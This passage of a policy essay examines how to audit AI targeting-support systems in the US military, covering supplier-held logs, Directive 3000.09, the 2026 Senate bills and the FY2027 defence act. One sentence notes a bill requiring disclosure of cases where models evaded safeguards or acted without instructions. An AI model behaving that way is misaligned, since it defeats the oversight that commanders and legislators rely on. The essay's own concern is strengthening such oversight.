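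These auditors could compensate for one another's weaknesses. The inspector general's staff could choose the random sample, and the unit could explain the local situation. A congressional committee could then receive the full results, while the public could learn how many decisions were examined and how many had flaws.

### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House legal adviser, describes AI models whose reasoning even their users cannot follow as a black box inside another, the national security establishment, which keeps its work secret. Deeks worries that officials will become less able to show that their actions are lawful and competent, or to give reasons for them.

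Democracies have ways to cope with secrecy or opacity alone. A few people with clearances, including legislators, inspectors general and government lawyers, check secret programmes on the public's behalf and can ask an official to explain a decision. When a civilian AI model is opaque, researchers around the world can test it and publish its failures. Secrecy prevents those researchers from testing a military model, and if the model is also opaque, the official may have no explanation to give the legislators.

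In the case of the grocer's truck, a senator with full clearance could ask why the system ranked the vehicle first, and the command might be unable to answer even after handing over every record it had, including the score of 87 per cent. A researcher could have found the answer by testing the model, but would not know the model existed.

Secrecy makes national security programs hard to oversee even when they don't involve AI. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff had security clearances and reviewed more than six million pages, but they didn't finish until 2012, and the public didn't see a redacted summary until the end of 2014. During the dispute over the study, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using.

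Deeks proposes a law for the riskiest uses of AI in national security, modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and tell the congressional intelligence committees. She wants lawyers to take part while engineers are still designing a system, and the people who oversee it to have more technical expertise. She also looks to less formal checks, such as allies refusing to share intelligence with a system they distrust, or technology companies objecting to how a government uses their products.

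The covert action model suits rare decisions. No president could personally approve 1,000 targets a day, and a committee that received 1,000 notices would not read them. The model works better for the decision to start using a kind of system, which a senior official might make a few times a year. Someone else would still have to check how staff used the system afterwards.

More security clearances and more notices would not show auditors how a model reaches its advice. Auditors can partly work this out by experimenting on the model. They can run it again with a newer image or a different query and see whether the advice changes, as technicians might do in an after-action review. They can do this without understanding the model's weights, but they need a working copy of the model, which may belong to a company.

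### Records that the supplier controls

A command's log might show an analyst's query and the ranked list that came back. The supplier may hold the rest of the evidence, such as the model version, the filters that removed some answers, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the analyst never sees). Any of these could have altered the ranking. An inspector general who obtained every file at the headquarters could therefore miss the cause of an error.

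Suppliers have understandable reasons to resist keeping records and sharing them with auditors. Their prompts and methods are trade secrets, old versions cost money to keep, and the records could be used against them in court. But no one under audit, whether a supplier or a military unit, should be the only keeper of the evidence.

The number of suppliers is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed in May to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, which it had tried to remove from its systems, and the two were still in dispute in October. If an investigator wanted to rerun a query that Anthropic's Claude had answered in the first days of the Iran war, the Pentagon would need the company's help unless it had kept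 a working copy of that version.

Vincent's article describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would make companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million report more to the Pentagon. They would have to describe their security measures, disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material.

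Seven days is a long time in a fast campaign, since American forces would hit almost 2,400 targets in a week at the average rate of the US strikes on Iran. The bill also deals mainly with spying, theft and sabotage. The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers from the required reports, but the bill would not settle who keeps the targeting logs. A smaller company that wrote the ranking software might also fall below the $100 million threshold.

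A contract could settle the matter more directly by giving the command ownership of its logs, requiring a copy of them on a server that the supplier cannot alter, and obliging the supplier to keep for several years each version used in operations. It should also let government auditors test those versions. A command has the most bargaining power before it signs, because replacing a system that thousands of staff already use is slow and expensive.

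### US rules on weapons and on advice

The main US policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. These systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

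A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected, but it may point out possible targets or rank those already selected. Software that ranks targets can therefore fall under the directive when it is part of a missile launcher. It generally falls outside the directive when it displays the same ranking on a headquarters map, although an officer who acts on the ranking could make the same mistake in either case.

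The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to AI that gives advice. One of them calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but it is mostly about how engineers build a system. A project could document its training data thoroughly and still keep no record of what an officer saw on screen at a particular time.

Congress has also begun to regulate the models themselves. The defence authorisation act for 2026, one of the annual laws that set military policy, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the act also sets up a committee of senior officials to form policy on the risks of advanced AI. Assessing a model can help the Pentagon decide whether to use it, but provides no evidence about a particular strike.

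### The 2026 bills on records

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and three of the bills cover record-keeping. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to retain records of targeting decisions, Gillibrand's would require systems to have logs and audit mechanisms, and Senator Adam Schiff's would create repositories for incidents and system failures.

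The difference matters if nobody discovers an error, for example because no patrol ever reports that the truck belonged to a grocer. Kelly's rule would preserve the record of the approval, and Gillibrand's would give an auditor a way to find the mistake in a random sample. Schiff's repository would contain nothing about the strike, because nobody would have known to report it. If a patrol did report the truck, a repository could reveal that six other commands had made the same mistake, which might take months to discover from separate logs.

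Gillibrand's proposed *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most useful of the three for decision support. It expressly covers AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that combines intelligence or recommends targets. Before such software goes into operation, an official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that it met a list of requirements, including logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review".

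That is a good standard because it is based on what people will need the records for. A log that left out the age of the image would not be enough to investigate the truck strike. But the bill does not say what a log must contain, and officials would have to meet each requirement only "as appropriate to the application". A hurried official could therefore approve a log that recorded little more than the final tap on the screen.

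The bill's requirement to notify Congress has a similar weakness. The armed services committees would normally hear 15 days before the first operational use of a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. If "software that recommends targets" counts as one category, Congress would hear about the first such system but might not hear when a different model replaced it.

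Gillibrand's bill would also make suppliers' unauthorised tampering with system prompts, safety filters and update mechanisms a reportable incident. A routine update authorised by the supplier would not count under that provision, although it could alter the system's advice just as much.

Just Security finds that all the bills give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI. Most of their monitoring rules concern technical failures, and few specifically require anyone to record civilian harm or failures in how people used the software. If staff trusted a correctly displayed label too much, a rule that covers only technical failures would not require anyone to report it.

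Schiff's bill would name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. That would help an investigator who had to decide whether the analyst, the major or the colonel was responsible. But because the bill allows one commander to be named for a whole class, a general could be accountable for thousands of strikes that someone else had approved.

### The 2027 defence authorisation act

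The defence authorisation act for 2027 includes parts of these bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. The House passed its own version, and in October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the committee's bill.

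Section 1647 of the Senate version and sections 1502 and 1524 of the House version are the most relevant to audit.

| Provision | What it covers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647 | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | Human responsibility, realistic tests, training, reviews and an incident repository |
| House 1502 | AI systems across the Pentagon | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |
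| House 1524 | Weapons, and AI that influences decisions about force | An update of Directive 3000.09 with rules on auditability, traceability and accountability |

The Senate committee wrote more of the detail into its bill. Under section 1647, officials would sort systems into two tiers by risk and decide how much human judgement each tier needs. Operators would learn to question and override the output. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear human chain of command.

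Some of the Senate's language still fits weapons better than advice. It defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". A system that gives a colonel a ranked list does not itself use force, so the colonel instead needs to know where the ranking came from and what it left out. The definition also requires commanders and operators to understand the operational context. That requirement suits advice better, but a court or auditor would have to work out how much understanding is enough.

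Section 1524 of the House version would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 more clearly. It covers AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, so a supplier could not escape the rules by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But the Pentagon would write the new policy itself, and could satisfy the section with a general promise of traceability and no list of records.

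Section 1502, a version of the House incident programme, would cover any event in which AI could foreseeably cause unintended harm, so it could collect errors from logistics as well as targeting. Like Schiff's repositories, it depends on someone noticing that something went wrong. Together, the House's broad scope, the Senate's repository and Kelly's retention rule would do more than any one of them alone.

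The compromise text is dated 8 December 2026 and is not yet law. It is 4,110 pages long, according to Smith (2026) in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

The compromise *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains several provisions on testing. One deals with the deputy directors of the operational testing office and the availability of its annual reports, and others concern a repository for tests and evaluations and an alternative way of testing certain programmes. These provisions could give auditors better evidence of how a system performed before use, but auditors would still need records of the decisions people later made with it.

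Section numbers are unreliable for tracing the AI safeguards from one text to another. The incident programme, for example, was section 1501 rather than 1502 in an earlier House Armed Services Committee print. The wording matters more, because a rule that covers only "weapon systems" would leave out most decision support, and a repository without a duty to keep ordinary records would hold only the errors that people had already found.

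### Britain, NATO and international commitments

Britain regulates military AI mainly through internal policy, chiefly JSP 936. The National Audit Office can examine how the Ministry of Defence spends its money, and Parliament's defence committee can question ministers and officials. A public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 is the strongest instrument, as it can compel people to give evidence and produce documents.

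In 2022 the government chose Charles Haddon-Cave, who had reviewed the Nimrod crash, to lead such an inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan. That year the BBC reported that special forces staff had permanently deleted data from a server before military police could examine it. Legal power to demand a record is of little use if nobody has preserved it. Keeping a copy of a decision support system's log outside the command would reduce the risk of losing the record.

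NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" as one of its six principles of responsible use. The principle gives allies a common vocabulary, but NATO has no inspectors who can demand a member's targeting logs.

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which is not legally binding and which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It expressly includes decision support, which makes it broader than Directive 3000.09. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a country's own defence personnel can audit, wording that leaves out legislators and foreign investigators. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

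### What the law of armed conflict requires

Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, countries must search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 also requires commanders to prevent, stop and report violations. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military rules require commanders to report credible information about possible violations.

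The law contains no general duty to investigate every civilian death in war as a crime, and it does not prescribe a format for logs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does require legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice counts as any of these. A country that thinks it does not could adopt an advisory targeting system without this review.

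Records still help determine whether a strike was lawful. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and lawyers judge them by the information reasonably available at the time. If the colonel's page showed that the image was over two hours old and that a newer one was one click away, an investigator might conclude that another check was feasible. If the page showed neither, the colonel has a better defence, and the investigator would turn to whoever designed the page or approved it for use.

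The outcome of a criminal investigation can depend heavily on evidence from the hours of the attack. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed only insurgents were at the tankers.

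The father of two boys who died took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2021 found the German investigation adequate. The investigators had used recordings of the radio traffic between the pilots and the ground, and thermal images from the aircraft, to help them compare Klein's account with what he had heard and seen that night. Klein had relied on a human informant, not on AI. If an AI system had classified everyone at the tankers as an insurgent, investigators would have needed its output, the data behind it and any warning on the screen.

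The Kunduz judgment concerned human rights law, which can set stricter requirements for investigations than the law of armed conflict does. Whether human rights law applies to a strike abroad often depends on the treaty and on how much control the country carrying out the strike has there. American forces do not face the same court, but the judgment is a useful model of what investigators need.

### Speed and secrecy

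Commanders have good reason to worry that duties like these will slow them down. According to Vincent, US defence officials have warned that the armed forces must use AI to make faster decisions against opposing militaries. If a launcher will fire in eight minutes, a form that takes three minutes to fill in could lead to deaths. Just Security notes that the US military tends to oppose restrictions on the pace or scale of its operations.

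The objection applies mainly to work that staff must do before a strike. An extra 30 seconds for each of 1,000 targets a day adds up to more than eight hours of staff time, when that time is most valuable. Automatic logging takes almost no staff time. The audit itself happens later, and people outside the targeting cell do most of the work.

Some rules deliberately slow a strike so that someone looks at the evidence, such as a rule requiring a colonel to open the video before approving the strike. A command can argue that the delay is not justified when the target is a launcher about to fire, and it may be right. The argument is much weaker for a fixed building that has been on a target list for years.

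Secrecy is the harder objection to audits, because they spread knowledge of what a force can detect and how it chooses targets. A foreign intelligence service may need to recruit only one person who has that knowledge. Security clearances reduce that risk but do not remove it. Auditors could read the records on the command's own network and take away only their findings, which would avoid creating another full copy to steal.

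Auditors could publish how many decisions they examined and how many serious flaws they found, such as three in 300 approvals, without giving an enemy much help. The conditions in which a system fails, such as a detector missing launchers under snow, would be far more useful to an enemy, so auditors could report those only to legislators with clearances. The public would then have to trust that the auditors had counted properly, which is easier if they do not work for the commander whose decisions they examined.

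Audit records can reveal that a system is recommending decoys, or that staff are rejecting real launchers. An enemy who keeps no such records may go on wasting missiles without knowing it. Some officers also fear that auditing will put a force at a disadvantage against such an enemy, and they could be right about the first hours of a war.

The shortage of suitable people may be a bigger obstacle than speed or secrecy. An auditor of these systems needs to understand targeting, software and the law, and to hold the right clearance. The people who come closest often work in the targeting cells or for the suppliers, so hiring them as auditors takes them away from operations, and they may soon be checking a former employer.
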